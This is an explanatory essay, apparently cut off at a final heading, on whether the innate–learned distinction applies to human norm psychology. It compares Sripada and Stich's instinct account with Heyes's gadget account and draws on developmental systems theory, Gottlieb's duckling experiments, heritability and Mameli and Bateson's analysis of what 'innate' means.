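# Whether the innate–learned distinction is well posed for social cognition

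## What do the two accounts of human norm-following claim?

Social norms are a group's informal rules about what its members may, must and must not do, such as how close to stand to a stranger, how to dress for a funeral and whom one may marry. Every known human society has them. Children pick them up early, adults mostly keep to them, and people who break them make others angry. Psychologists call the mental processes that let people acquire, obey and enforce these rules norm psychology, and they have disagreed for about twenty years about where those processes come from. Supporters of the instinct account think genetic evolution produced mechanisms specialised for norms. Supporters of the gadget account think children learn the specialised part from other people, much as they learn to read. This disagreement is a recent part of a long debate about whether human abilities are innate or learned,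 a question many biologists and philosophers consider a bad one. Whether it is a bad question for norm psychology depends on exactly what the two sides claim.

### A child, a puppet and a game

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught 24 three-year-olds a made-up game called "daxing". An adult and the child first used some blocks for ordinary building. Then the adult announced a new game and brought out a Styrofoam wall with holes of different sizes. One block, half red and half blue, served as a die, and a player could put a block into its matching hole only when the die came up blue. After the two had taken turns, a puppet named Max, worked by a second experimenter, started building with the blocks. Max had just said that he would dax too in half the trials, and that he would build instead of daxing in the other half.

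Max did the same thing every time, and only his announcement determined whether it was a mistake. The three-year-olds protested far more when it was. Some gave him orders, and others used the language of rules: "No! It does not go like this!" The gap remained when the researchers counted only the protests that used rule language. Two-year-olds, who got a simpler version of the game, also objected more to the mistakes, but without the rule-like wording. In a companion experiment, the children who had been quickest to correct Max during warm-up tasks also protested more later, so some children may have stayed silent because they were shy.

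The design rules out the explanation that the children simply disliked seeing blocks used for building, but it leaves open what they understood. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game differ from social norms, and that the puppet studies therefore offer limited evidence about how children come to understand social norms. This is a fair warning, but the case is still useful because both accounts offer a specific explanation of why a three-year-old should care how a puppet plays.

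An organism's genotype is its particular set of genes. A trait is any characteristic it ends up with, from blood type to a readiness to correct puppets. Learning is change in an individual through experience. Inheritance is the passing of something from one generation to the next. In humans it can be genetic, through DNA, or social, through teaching, imitation and talk. A trait can therefore be both inherited and learned, because a child has to learn whatever she inherits socially.

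A mechanism is domain-specific if it does one kind of mental job and domain-general if it does many. Reinforcement learning, the process by which animals learn to repeat actions that have been rewarded, is domain-general because it works for both finding food and pleasing one's parents. This distinction differs from the one between inherited and learned, though people often confuse the two. Skilled reading, for example, is among the most specialised mental processes, but it is learned, since writing is far too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for reading.

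### The instinct account

The model that still anchors the instinct account first appeared in 2006, and again in a volume of Stich's collected papers, where Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, describe a norm as a rule about what is required, permissible or forbidden that needs no law or institution behind it. People follow such rules as ends in themselves, over and above whatever they stand to gain. The model runs like this:

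1. Something in the child's surroundings signals that a norm is in force.
2. An acquisition mechanism registers the signal and infers the content of the rule.
3. The rule goes into a store, the "norm database".
4. An execution mechanism checks conduct, the child's own and other people's, against the stored rules.
5. It then produces a motive to comply and, when somebody else has broken a rule, a motive to punish.

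Sripada and Stich take both mechanisms to be innate. The acquisition mechanism starts early in life and works automatically, so nobody can switch it off, though it may wind down after adolescence. On this model, the child in the puppet case watches and plays, and her acquisition mechanism extracts the rule about the die and the holes. When Max announces that he will dax and then builds, the mismatch with the stored rule makes her want to correct him.

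Sripada and Stich admit that a good deal is missing from this sketch. They do not know what the signals in step 1 are, or whether the database holds sentences or remembered examples to which people compare new cases. Punishment may be one signal, but children acquire some rules before they have seen anyone punished for breaking them. Spoken instruction plays some part. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards found plenty of it both in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and in a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York.

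They are fairly firm that the rules themselves come from outside the person. They count a rule as innate if it would appear in a child's database across a wide range of environments, even where the people who raised the child did not hold it. Such rules ought to be universal, but no rule is known to hold in every human society. The ban on sex within the nuclear family comes closest, but brother–sister marriage was practised openly in Roman Egypt. They therefore doubt that any norms are innate.

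The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, the model's chief critic, who proposed the gadget account, sorts the evidence for innate mechanisms into four kinds: universality, importance, early development and intrinsic motivation. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023), she finds it unclear how any of these implies that the mechanisms are innate.

All human societies have norms, and the content of those norms varies enormously within a few recurring themes. The Semai of the Malaysian rainforest forbid hitting and even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America admire a display of fighting spirit. Sripada and Stich think that shared machinery with local content explains this pattern well. It does, but convergence might explain it too. Human groups face similar problems of living together and bring the same general intelligence to them, so they could have arrived separately at roughly similar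 solutions. Another argument for an inherited mechanism is that norms are important, since they govern food, sex and status, which bear directly on survival and reproduction. Heyes replies that literacy also matters a great deal, yet it has no dedicated inherited mechanism.

The developmental evidence for the instinct account is better. Children between three and five can tell norms from other social rules. When the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies, they found that much of the difference between adults of different societies was already present in nine-year-olds. Sripada and Stich are most struck that a child who learns that hitting babies is wrong doesn't also need to be taught to be angry with people who hit babies, which adults seldom teach. Heyes replies that children also learn without deliberate teaching, because adults unintentionally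 convey their attitudes through tone of voice and passing remarks. For instance, when Western parents go through a picture book with a child, they mention fairness more when explaining why one should help members of one's own group than when discussing outsiders. Early appearance supports the instinct account only if the child had no earlier chance to learn, and few researchers have checked this.

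For motivation, the showpiece is an experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. They put 240 people into anonymous groups of four and gave each person 20 money units to keep or to invest in a common project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members. A player who invested g units, in a group whose investments came to G, therefore ended the round with

20 − g + 0.4 × G.

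Each unit invested cost the investor a net 0.6 and earned the group 1.6 in total. If everyone invested everything, each player got 32 units. If no one invested, each got 20. A lone free-rider among three full investors got 44. After each round, players could pay one unit to take three from another player. Groups changed every round, so punishers gained nothing if the players they punished later invested more. Even so, 84.3 percent of players punished at least once in six rounds, and 34.3 percent did so five times or more.

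Heyes accepts that people will punish for its own sake, but disputes that this takes a norm-specific mechanism. Players may half-believe that they will meet the culprit again, carry over a habit that has benefited them elsewhere, or have learned from others that cheats deserve to be punished. She adds that costly punishment on behalf of third parties seems to be rare outside the laboratory when nobody is watching. This last point is more relevant to how strong and how distinctively human the motive is than to where it comes from.

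### The gadget account

Heyes starts from behaviour rather than defining norms as rules, because it is unclear what kind of thing a rule is if nobody has written it down, spoken it or put it into a mental sentence. She defines normative behaviour as complying with what one's group approves, enforcing it on others, or commenting on what people ought and ought not to do. She proposes two layers of mental process to explain these behaviours.

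The lower layer is implicit, meaning fast, automatic and unconscious. Its processes are genetically inherited, shared with many other animals, and not specific to norms. A small child learns that giving brings hugs just as she learns that reaching brings toys. With repetition, doing the approved thing can become pleasant in itself. Heyes imagines Victorian children who stood up whenever an adult entered the room, at first for the smiles it earned and later from habit, so that they would have found it hard to stop if told to. Enforcement can start just as simply. People and other animals like what is familiar, and they tend to find unexpected events disagreeable. A child therefore feels well disposed towards someone who does the usual thing. If she sees something odd, she feels bad and acts in an unfriendly way, without thinking of a rule.

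The upper layer is explicit reasoning about what is allowed, required or forbidden. It starts to emerge when a child represents what other people expect as well as what they do, and it grows in influence through middle childhood. Heyes argues that this layer is specialised for norms, so she disagrees with the view that people merely apply general intelligence to social rules. But she also argues that children build it from general reasoning and mindreading (the ability to work out what others think and want), with the help of conversation. She calls the result a cognitive gadget, meaning a distinctively human mechanism that does one kind of job, that each child builds through social interaction, and that cultural selection has shaped. Cultural selection works like natural selection, except that variants pass from person to person by learning. Groups whose ways of thinking about norms worked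 well passed them on to more people.

Heyes's evidence for the upper layer is suggestive. Children in China repay kindness shown to a third party at age three, while children in Germany do so at five. Ten- to fifteen-year-olds whose parents and friends draw out their opinions on moral questions progress further in moral reasoning. Children whose parents use more auxiliary verbs such as "must" and "should" also use more of them. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because parents also pass on their genes, and a correlation between parent and child cannot separate genetic influence from learning. Heyes calls for research that records children's opportunities to learn as carefully as it records their genes.

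In Heyes's view, children protest in experiments like the one with Max because the puppet's action upsets their predictions and threatens them with the loss of an approving smile. They have learned that "No!" and "must" are useful for changing what somebody else is doing. The daxing experiment complicates this explanation. The child had just been building with blocks herself, and Max built with them in both conditions, so the familiarity of the action cannot explain why she protested in only one. Heyes would have to say that the child had learned to expect certain moves after the word "dax". This is possible, as the implicit processes in her account keep track of what usually happens in similar circumstances, but it brings the lean explanation closer to the rich one. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023), who work on these experiments, accept many of her criticisms of the instinct account but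 think that these criticisms do not justify an alternative quite as lean as hers.

The gadget account divides the sources of human development into three: nature, nurture and culture. Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, objects that researchers into morality recognize only the first two. Nature is information about the environment that natural selection has gathered and DNA carries. Nurture is information that a developing individual gets by dealing directly with the world, including other people. Culture is information that people inherit through social interaction. For example, West African children learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc until it is safe to eat. A child who tried to discover the method alone would probably die of cyanide poisoning first. Nurture therefore includes learning *about* people, while culture involves learning *from* them. A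 child who notices that her uncle gets cross before lunch has learned something about him. If she learns his recipe from him, she comes to know something similar to what he knows, because he knows it.

### What the two sides share

The two accounts overlap more than their labels suggest. Both sides hold that people learn the content of norms from those around them, and that genes matter. Heyes states that nature and nurture contribute to every biological characteristic of every organism, and her list of genetic contributions to norm psychology includes a bias towards faces and voices, a heightened taste for social reward, and better learning and memory than other primates have. Both sides also accept that norms are universal and important, that normative behaviour appears early, and that people keep and enforce norms for their own sake. They even agree that adult humans have mental processes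 specialised for norms, and that some form of selection fitted those processes to that function.

The remaining disagreement is narrower and has two parts. The first is over whether genetic evolution produced any mechanisms specifically for norms. Sripada and Stich say it produced two. Heyes says it adjusted general-purpose mechanisms, and that these alone are enough to produce young children's compliance and protest. The second is over the origin of adults' specialised thinking about norms. On the instinct account, the foundations of this thinking are inherited genetically, while on the gadget account people learn it from others. A three-year-old's protest bears mainly on the first disagreement, and what a fourteen-year-old says about fairness bears mainly on the second.

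The usual way to argue such matters is from the poverty of the stimulus. Noam Chomsky made the argument famous for language, and some philosophers and psychologists have extended it to morality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) recounts. Its general form does not depend on the subject:

1. By a certain age, children reliably have some competence.
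2. The experience they have had by then holds too little information for a learner without prior leanings to arrive at that competence and not at some other.
3. So children bring something to the task that favours it.

The argument is valid, and Heyes accepts it as a sound general basis for inferring genetic inheritance. Its success depends on the second premise and on what counts as experience. Almost any child would fail to reach adult competence with norms if she had to work everything out alone, but that shows only that she inherits something, whether through genes or from other people. The argument supports genetic inheritance in particular only if experience falls short even when it includes everything the child could have learned from others. Even then, what she inherits genetically might be a mechanism for norms or just a general inclination to treat what adults do as how things are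 done.

The adult explained the rule of the daxing game, so the children had plenty of evidence for it. A poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is more promising for the step from knowing the rule to enforcing it on others, since nobody told the children to correct Max. But a three-year-old has presumably heard "not like that" many times, and without some record of how often and from whom, premise 2 is a guess. Heyes's fuller scheme for weighing such evidence belongs with the restatement of the dispute in terms of learning biases.

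### Four tests of a well-posed question

A dispute can be lively, and full of good experiments, while the question behind it is badly put. There are four things to check.

The two sides must use their terms in the same sense. Sripada and Stich call a rule innate if it would emerge across a wide range of environments, even where the people around a child lack it. Heyes, who uses the word only because her opponents do, takes it to mean that a trait is inherited mainly genetically rather than socially. A rule could meet the first definition without meeting the second. Suppose every child got hurt in scuffles and independently worked out a rule against hitting. The rule would emerge nearly everywhere, whatever the parents thought, but children would not have inherited it either genetically or socially. "Innate" also has several other meanings.

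A well-posed question has possible answers that exclude one another and together cover the cases. "Innate or learned?" may not meet either condition. Heyes's own account describes learned processes built on an innate base, so the answer for norm psychology as a whole is "both". Other positions belong to neither camp. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that children learn moral rules by general-purpose statistical reasoning, starting from a rich inherited stock of concepts such as agent, intention and cause. Westra and Andrews (2023) are sympathetic to the gadget model but think that norm psychology involves a wider range of processes than the model allows.

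Some observation must be able to decide the matter, and here the prospects are better because Heyes has proposed experiments. Experimenters could make the puppet's wrong move as familiar to the children as the right one, or reward the children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general-purpose learning drives the children's protest, it should fade in the first case and reverse in the second, so that they object when the puppet copies the adult. If they are applying stored rules, neither change should make much difference. These are good tests of whether the protest rests on a rule, but it is less clear that they test where the ability to apply rules came from, because a child who applies rules at three might have learned to do so at two.

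Last, the answer must support the conclusions that people draw from it. Heyes argues that if norm psychology is a gadget, it is less secure than the instinct account implies, political and economic upheaval could change it quickly, and parents, teachers and lawyers bear more responsibility for maintaining it. These conclusions follow only if what people learn from others is easier to lose or change than what they inherit through their genes. Perhaps it usually is, but the Victorian children in her own example could hardly stop themselves from standing up when an adult came in, even though they had learned to do so.

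## Why do developmental systems theorists reject the distinction?

Biologists had a similar argument about birds before psychologists argued about norms. Around the Second World War, the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz and his Dutch colleague Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, which treats an animal's behaviour as an evolved characteristic, much like its skeleton. They drew a sharp line between innate and acquired behaviour. A group of American psychologists attacked that line, and their successors, who call their position developmental systems theory, came to reject sorting traits into innate and learned altogether. They hold that each trait develops from a system of genetic and non-genetic resources, and that no single resource contains the plan for it.

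### What a deprivation experiment can show

Lorenz and Tinbergen counted a behaviour as innate if it was constant in form, typical of the species, able to develop in an animal reared alone, and complete the first time the animal performed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) describes their main tool, the deprivation experiment. An experimenter would raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species. If the bird sang the normal song in spring, they counted the song as innate.

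In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that this conclusion goes too far. A bird raised out of earshot of other birds still has food, light, warmth, a moving body and its own voice. If it sings normally, the experimenter has learned that it did not need to hear other birds under these conditions, but not whether its song depended on any of these other factors. Lehrman could cite existing studies of behaviour that looked innate by the ethologists' standards, because it was typical of the species and appeared in isolated animals, but still depended on feedback from the environment.

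By 1963 Tinbergen had come to think that the word "innate" was a harmful guide to research, and he accepted that a deprivation experiment can show only that a given factor had no influence. Lorenz never abandoned the dichotomy, though he later applied it to the information behind a behaviour rather than to the behaviour itself.

The experiment is still useful if we accept Lehrman's objection. If somebody claims that a young bird learns its song from its father, we can test this by raising the bird without its father, and a normal song would refute the claim. But it would not show that the song develops independently of experience.

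The opposite result can mislead too. *How not to identify innate behaviors* imagines a chick whose pecking may depend on red spots inside its eggshell. Heating or chilling the egg would remove the spots, but it might also disrupt other processes that pecking depends on, so a chick's failure to peck would be weak evidence that the spots matter. Real isolation experiments have the same problem. In *Social interaction with siblings is necessary for visual imprinting*, Lickliter and Gottlieb (1985) let day-old ducklings follow a stuffed mallard hen for half an hour. The ducklings later preferred the look of a mallard hen only if they had also had free contact with other ducklings. Isolating a duckling to remove its mother's influence therefore removes its siblings' influence as well.

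Poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments have the same structure. If Chomsky is right about grammar, every normal childhood is a deprivation experiment, because the speech children hear lacks the information they would need to learn it. Lehrman's caution then applies here too. Showing that children lacked one source of information, such as an instruction to correct Max the puppet, does not show that they lacked all the others.

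### The duckling's own voice

The American psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found the most famous example of an experience that nobody had thought to remove. Soon after hatching, a mallard duckling has to follow its mother out of the nest, which it does by approaching her assembly call. Ducklings that hatch in an incubator and have never met a hen also approach the call. When one loudspeaker plays the mallard call and another plays the wood duck call, mallard and wood ducklings each go to the call of their own species. By Lorenz's test, these preferences are innate.

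*Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development* (Gottlieb, 1991) reports that mallard ducklings recognize their species' maternal call by its rate, about four notes a second, while wood ducklings recognize theirs by a falling pitch at around 1,200 hertz. Gottlieb noticed that ducklings start peeping before they hatch. Each species' ducklings make sounds with the same feature they respond to in the maternal call. So Gottlieb muted ducklings before they hatched and kept them where they could not hear their siblings. These birds did not show the usual strong preference for their own species' call.

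Recordings of the ducklings' contact call restored the preference when played at four notes a second, but at 2.1 or 5.8 notes a second they worked no better than silence. Muted ducklings that heard a chicken's maternal call came to prefer it to a wood duck's, though hearing it would not have affected normal ducklings. Gottlieb then found that muted mallards would attach themselves to another species even when the mallard call was playing as the alternative. He admits he had thought this impossible, and tried it only after considering that normal experience might also protect a duckling from the wrong attachments.

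The duckling's preference for the call is a good case to compare with norm psychology because it is a social response that appears early and throughout the species, yet it depends on a particular experience. That experience is not learning in the everyday sense, because the duckling develops the preference without having heard the call, so neither "innate" nor "learned" describes the preference well.

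A defender of innateness can still draw on this result, because the duckling provides the experience for itself, so almost every duckling that hatches has had it. *Origins of Knowledge* emphasizes that the duckling's hearing is tuned so that the little it experiences in the egg is enough. This is a fair reading, but on this reading the preference still needs a particular input, and the duckling's sensitivity to that input is what has to be explained.

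### Development as construction

Developmental systems theorists treat Gottlieb's ducklings as typical of development. In *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), the psychologist Susan Oyama criticised the idea that genes contain a program that development carries out. She argued that the effect of any factor, genetic or not, depends on its role in the larger system. In the 1990s, the philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray turned this criticism into a theory of development and evolution.

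Developmental systems theorists start from the idea that each stage of development helps produce the next. Griffiths and Hochman (2015), in *Developmental Systems Theory*, give the example of male rats. A mother rat licks the genital area of her male pups more than that of her female pups because their urine differs, and it differs because the male pups have already started to develop as males. Normal male sexual development depends on this extra licking. The environment that shapes the pup is thus partly a product of the pup's earlier development. Lehrman had already argued in 1953 that the interaction that matters is between organism and environment, not between heredity and environment, and that the organism is different at each stage.

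People often grant the truism that every trait needs both genes and an environment, then go back to asking which of the two a trait is really due to. Griffiths and Gray object to this second step. The idea that genes hold a plan makes whatever agrees with the plan look like the organism's true nature and everything else look like interference. But if the outcome comes into being only during development, there is no plan for the environment to interfere with.

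The theorists also define inheritance more broadly. Along with DNA, an animal inherits chemical gradients in the egg, chemical marks that regulate its genes, bacteria that live inside it, food, warmth and care. Griffiths and Stotz, in *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, add the incubation mounds that male brush turkeys build, the flock that a young cowbird needs to develop normal behaviour, and the territories that male scrub jays take over from their fathers. Each generation uses such resources to rebuild the life cycle, the whole series of events from conception to death, and in this theory the life cycle is what evolves.

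The philosopher Kim Sterelny, writing with Michael Dickison and Kelly Smith in 1996, accepted much of the evidence but drew a more modest conclusion. In the standard picture, which Richard Dawkins popularized, evolution is a competition between replicators, things that pass on copies of themselves. Sterelny and colleagues proposed to keep this picture and admit that some replicators are not genes. Griffiths and Gray replied with the example of cuckoos. Two populations of a parasitic bird could have the same mechanism for attaching themselves to a host species, and one could still do better because it happened to have the better host. The birds pass on their attachment to that host, but they do not copy the host. This reply seems right for cuckoos but matters less for norms. Customs and ways of teaching are copied from person to person, so they count as inherited on Sterelny's narrower view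 as well. Both views therefore allow for the social inheritance that Heyes's gadget account requires.

### Chromosomes and nest temperature

The theory's hardest claim to accept is parity. According to this thesis, whenever someone proposes a role in development that only genes can play, some non-genetic factor also plays it. The proposed role would therefore not justify treating everything other than genes as background.

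A popular proposal is that only genes carry information about development. In the mathematical theory of communication, one thing carries information about another if knowing the state of the first reduces uncertainty about the second. In humans and other mammals, a Y chromosome normally makes the embryo develop as male, so the chromosomes carry information about sex. *Probabilistic epigenesis* (Gottlieb, 2007) lists various reptiles in which incubation temperature determines sex. Two eggs with the same genes can produce a male and a female if one lies in warmer sand. Nest temperature therefore carries information about sex in the same sense as a Y chromosome does, so the claim that only genes carry developmental information is false in this sense.

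The Y chromosome does not contain instructions for building a whole male body, any more than warm sand contains instructions for building an ovary. In both cases a simple difference sets off one of two elaborate processes, which draw on the rest of the genome and on much else in the egg.

The biologist John Maynard Smith accepted that information in this thin sense is everywhere, and proposed a richer sense. On his account, a gene carries information about the outcome for which natural selection retained it, much as a sentence has a meaning as well as effects. Sand temperature carries no such information, because natural selection did not retain the sun's heat for its effect on turtles. Griffiths and Hochman reply that other non-genetic factors do have a history of selection, such as the chemical gradients in the fertilised egg that determine which end of the body will be the front. These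 gradients are enough to refute the claim that only genes carry information in the richer sense, though nest temperature alone would not be.

### Are all causes alike?

Lehrman and Lorenz met in Paris in 1954 at a conference that Lehrman's teacher T. C. Schneirla and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane also attended. Kohn (2024) republishes the discussion in *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954*. Haldane compared genes to a flame, saying that when paper burns, the flame causes the burning, not the qualities of the paper. Schneirla answered that one also has to consider the kind of paper, how it was prepared, the match and the state of the air.

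Schneirla was right that the fire needs all of these, but necessary causes can still differ in kind. Biologists call a cause permissive if it must be present for an outcome to occur but doesn't affect which outcome occurs, and instructive if its state determines which of several outcomes occurs. In the development of a turtle's sex, oxygen is permissive and temperature is instructive.

The philosopher James Woodward has made a related idea precise, which he calls causal specificity. A radio's power switch has two positions, and it must be on for any sound to come out. Its tuning dial has many positions, and different positions give different programmes. A cause is more specific the more it resembles the dial. By this measure, DNA looks special after all. Changes in a gene's sequence can produce many different changes in a protein's sequence, while changes in the oxygen supply mostly make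 development go better or worse. Nest temperature is instructive, but it isn't very specific because it has only two outcomes.

Critics such as the philosophers Kenneth Waters and Marcel Weber accuse supporters of parity of refusing to admit that any cause can matter more than another. Supporters deny this, and they also have a partial answer on specificity. Cells can cut and rejoin the working copy of a gene in different ways, and signals from the environment can affect which way they do it, so non-genetic factors also help determine a protein's sequence. This shows that specificity is not unique to DNA, but whether other factors are equally specific has to be measured for each trait.

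Experiments on birds show that both experience and differences inside the animal can be instructive. Hearing calls at 2.1 or 5.8 notes a second did not help ducklings, and hearing the chicken call led them to follow chickens, so what a duckling hears is instructive. But *When sounds come alive* describes an experiment in which researchers transplanted developing neural tubes, the part of an embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord, from quail into chickens. The chicks came to prefer quail calls. This difference came from inside the animal and was just as instructive, even if it needed some experience of sound to take effect.

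These terms describe the dispute over norms better than "innate" and "learned" do. The philosophers Slobodan Perovic and Ljiljana Radenovic, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, think that present-day believers in innate mental structure mostly claim that the environment is merely permissive at some stage. They cite research on kinship words. Small children think of an uncle as someone who resembles other uncles. Around age four, they come to understand the whole system of kinship terms at once, and this happens at about the same age across languages that divide up relatives very differently. The talk around them seems permissive for this change, but it is instructive about which system they acquire.

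Whether a cause is instructive or permissive therefore depends on the outcome being explained. On the instinct account, other people are instructive causes of which norms a child acquires, but largely permissive causes of her mechanisms for acquiring and enforcing norms. On the gadget account, they are instructive causes of those specialised mechanisms too. A developmental systems theorist can understand both claims, and either could be true.

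### One individual in two populations

Many people hope to avoid such distinctions by asking for a percentage. They want to know how much of a person's aggression, say, comes from her genes and how much from her upbringing. For a single individual this number does not exist, and the reason is easiest to see from a norm of reaction. This is the function from environments to outcomes for a given genotype, and it has nothing to do with social norms. Suppose that genotypes A and B get these scores on some trait:

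| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 10 | 20 |
| Genotype B | 15 | 15 |

Ann has genotype A, grew up in environment 2 and scores 20. If she had genotype B instead, she would score 15, so her genes seem to contribute 5 points. If she had genotype A but had grown up in environment 1, she would score 10, so her environment seems to contribute 10 points. These shares total 15 points, but changing both her genotype and her environment would lower her score by only 5, to 15. The total differs from the combined effect because what her genotype contributes depends on where she grew up.

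If the two genotypes had responded to the change of environment in the same way, the difference due to genes and the difference due to environment would have added up to the total difference. It would still make no sense to divide Ann's own 20 points into a genetic part and an environmental part, because she could not exist without both genes and an environment.

Whether Ann differs from other people for genetic or for environmental reasons depends on who the other people are. If everyone in her population grows up in environment 2, half with genotype A and half with genotype B, they score 20 or 15, and every difference is genetic. If everyone has genotype A and half grow up in each environment, they score 10 or 20, and every difference is environmental. Ann has the same genes, the same upbringing and the same score of 20 in both populations.

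Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a population, that is associated with genetic differences. It is 100 percent in the first population and zero in the second. It can be zero even when genes plainly affect the trait. If a population contains all four combinations of genotype and environment in equal numbers, A and B both average 15, so knowing someone's genotype alone does not help predict her score. The variance is 12.5, half of it associated with the environment and half with the interaction between genotype and environment, which arises because A responds to the environment and B does not.

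Real norms of reaction cross and converge like this. In a study that Gottlieb reanalyses, Cooper and Zubek (1958) took rats from strains bred to be good ("bright") or bad ("dull") at finding their way through mazes, and reared some of each in rich surroundings and some in bare ones. After the rich rearing the dull rats made as few errors as the bright ones, and after the bare rearing the bright rats made as many errors as the dull ones. The strains differed only under the ordinary laboratory conditions in which they had been selected. The test may explain part of this, since a maze that is too easy or too hard hides differences, but experiments on mice had a similar result. Kathryn Hood and Robert Cairns bred mice for high and low aggression, keeping each generation in isolation after weaning. When Hood reared some of the aggressive line in groups, their aggression dropped to the level of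 the peaceful line, even after 39 generations of selection.

The pattern extends beyond a few odd cases. Gupta and Lewontin raised 32 strains of fruit fly at three temperatures and two egg densities. When the temperature changed, the order of the two strains reversed in 30 to 45 percent of pairwise comparisons.

Heritability therefore cannot measure innateness. Few traits seem more innate than the number of legs a person has, but its heritability is low because almost everybody is born with two, and most people who lack one lost it to an accident or disease. Conversely, children have to learn to read, but giving them all the same schooling would make differences in reading more heritable, because differences in teaching would no longer contribute. A twin study of norm-following would help explain why people in one society differ in how strictly they keep its norms. It would not settle whether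 humans inherit a mechanism for norms, because on both accounts nearly everybody ends up with the ability to follow them.

### Is the theory any use to an experimenter?

If the effect of every factor depends on the state of every other factor, an experimenter may not know where to begin. This is a serious objection, and some of what the theory's supporters have written makes it worse. Gottlieb calls the norm of reaction "essentially nonpredictive" because nobody can know how a new environment will affect development without trying it. *Probabilistic epigenesis* recommends studies that combine several genes with several life experiences, and claims that these can work with smaller samples than usual. That is hard to believe, because two genes with two variants each, combined with two experiences that a person either had or did not have, already make 16 groups to fill.

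Still, this way of thinking led Gottlieb, in his duckling experiments, to look for an experience inside the egg and then to try a choice test, which gave a surprising result. *Exposure to calls before hatching affects the post-hatching behaviour of domestic chickens* extends this work to another species, and *Probabilistic Epigenetics* tries to give Gottlieb's central ideas the exact information-theoretic form they lacked. The theory seems to help researchers avoid accepting some explanations too early, but it is a poor guide to which of the many possible influences to test first. To choose, an experimenter needs a specific hypothesis about the trait. Gottlieb had one because the ducklings were audibly peeping in their shells.

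### What the critique leaves of the two accounts of norms

Lehrman, Gottlieb and their successors have shown that a trait can appear early, in isolation and throughout a species, and still depend on a particular experience. This supports Heyes's doubts about the evidence from universality and early development. The argument from importance commits what Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry called the "phylogeny fallacy", which is answering a question about how a trait develops with a reason why it evolved. The fact that norms helped our ancestors live together may explain why humans have a psychology for them, but it doesn't explain how a child develops that psychology.

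A developmental systems theorist will suspect that Heyes's gadget account keeps the old distinction and merely divides traits into three parts, nature, nurture and culture, instead of two. The suspicion is justified if each of the three is supposed to account for a share of a trait. But Heyes mostly treats them as different routes by which information reaches a child, and the objection is much less damaging to that view.

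Sripada and Stich would call a rule innate if its norm of reaction is flat over a wide range of environments. Developmental systems theory allows for flat norms of reaction. Mallard ducklings, for example, end up preferring the mallard call almost wherever they hatch. Gottlieb argues that a flat norm of reaction still needs an explanation, and part of the explanation in this case was that almost every duckling peeps in the egg. Similarly, almost every human child grows up among people who correct one another. Whether that experience contributes to norm psychology as peeping contributes to the duckling's preference is an empirical question, and both sides could be wrong about it.

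## Does "innate" name one property or several?

Sripada and Stich use "innate" to mean that a trait emerges across many environments, while Heyes uses it to mean that a trait is inherited mainly through genes. This difference would matter little if traits with one of these properties nearly always had the other. If they don't, a psychologist can find good evidence that a trait emerges across many environments and wrongly believe she has evidence that it is inherited mainly through genes.

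Psychologists were making this mistake a century ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the American psychologist Knight Dunlap, who complained in 1919 that a writer had credited humans with a "pugnacious instinct" and then inferred that there would always be wars. Dunlap did not object to grouping fights, quarrels and battles under one heading, but that grouping is no evidence that people will go on fighting however they grow up.

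### Twenty-six definitions

In *Innateness and the sciences* (2006), the philosopher Matteo Mameli and the biologist Patrick Bateson considered 26 candidates for a scientific definition that could replace the everyday idea of innateness. They wanted a definition that scientists could use and that picked out roughly the traits people already call innate. All 26 had problems, and they rejected 18 outright.

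If "innate" means that genes alone produce a trait, no trait is innate, because genes do nothing without other resources. Every trait is innate if the word means only that genes influence the trait, or that the trait is insensitive to some change in the environment. The development of normal human limbs, for example, depends on whether the mother takes the drug thalidomide during pregnancy but not, as far as anyone knows, on how much television she watches.

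Seven more candidates rely on ideas that are themselves unclear or disputed, such as genetic information, learning or normal development. If "normal" means statistically common, for example, the innateness of a trait can change with people's habits. If everyone took Prozac, taking it would be normal, and the euphoria it produced would count as innate. High heritability fails because, as Ann's case showed, it depends on who else is in the population. Three candidates are rough versions of better ones on the list. "Present at birth", for instance, excludes sexual and parental behaviour that appears only in adulthood, so Mameli and Bateson prefer "appears reliably at a particular stage of life".

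They call the eight remaining properties i-properties. Each is useful to biologists and captures part of what people mean by "innate". The table gives their verdicts on four traits. Phenylketonuria (PKU) is a genetic disorder that a special diet can prevent. The osprey is a bird of prey that becomes good at catching fish only after long practice.

| I-property | Infant's smile | PKU | Osprey's fishing | Belief that water is a liquid |
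|---|---|---|---|---|
| It appears reliably at a particular stage of life | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Only conditions foreign to the species' evolution would produce an alternative | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It comes neither from a mechanism evolved to fit traits to circumstances nor from conditions foreign to the species' evolution | yes | yes | no | no |
| Other adaptive features depend on it | partly | partly | partly | not really |
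| An evolved mechanism protects its development | yes | no | partly | not really |
| An evolved mechanism preserves it once it has developed | no | no | no | yes |
| It is typical of the species | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Natural selection spread it by acting on genetic differences | yes | no | yes | possibly |

Suppose that a mutation once made some ospreys inclined to learn to fish, and they had more offspring. Fishing would then be a genetic adaptation that every osprey has to learn. If norm psychology developed in the same way, Sripada and Stich would be right that genetic evolution favoured it, and Heyes would be right that children learn it.

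Mameli and Bateson made these judgements themselves, and they chose the traits to make a point. Their examples also include grooming in rats, which has all eight properties, and the belief that the Earth is round, which has none. A few hand-picked cases are enough to show that no two of these properties are the same, but not how often the properties occur together.

### Do the eight go together?

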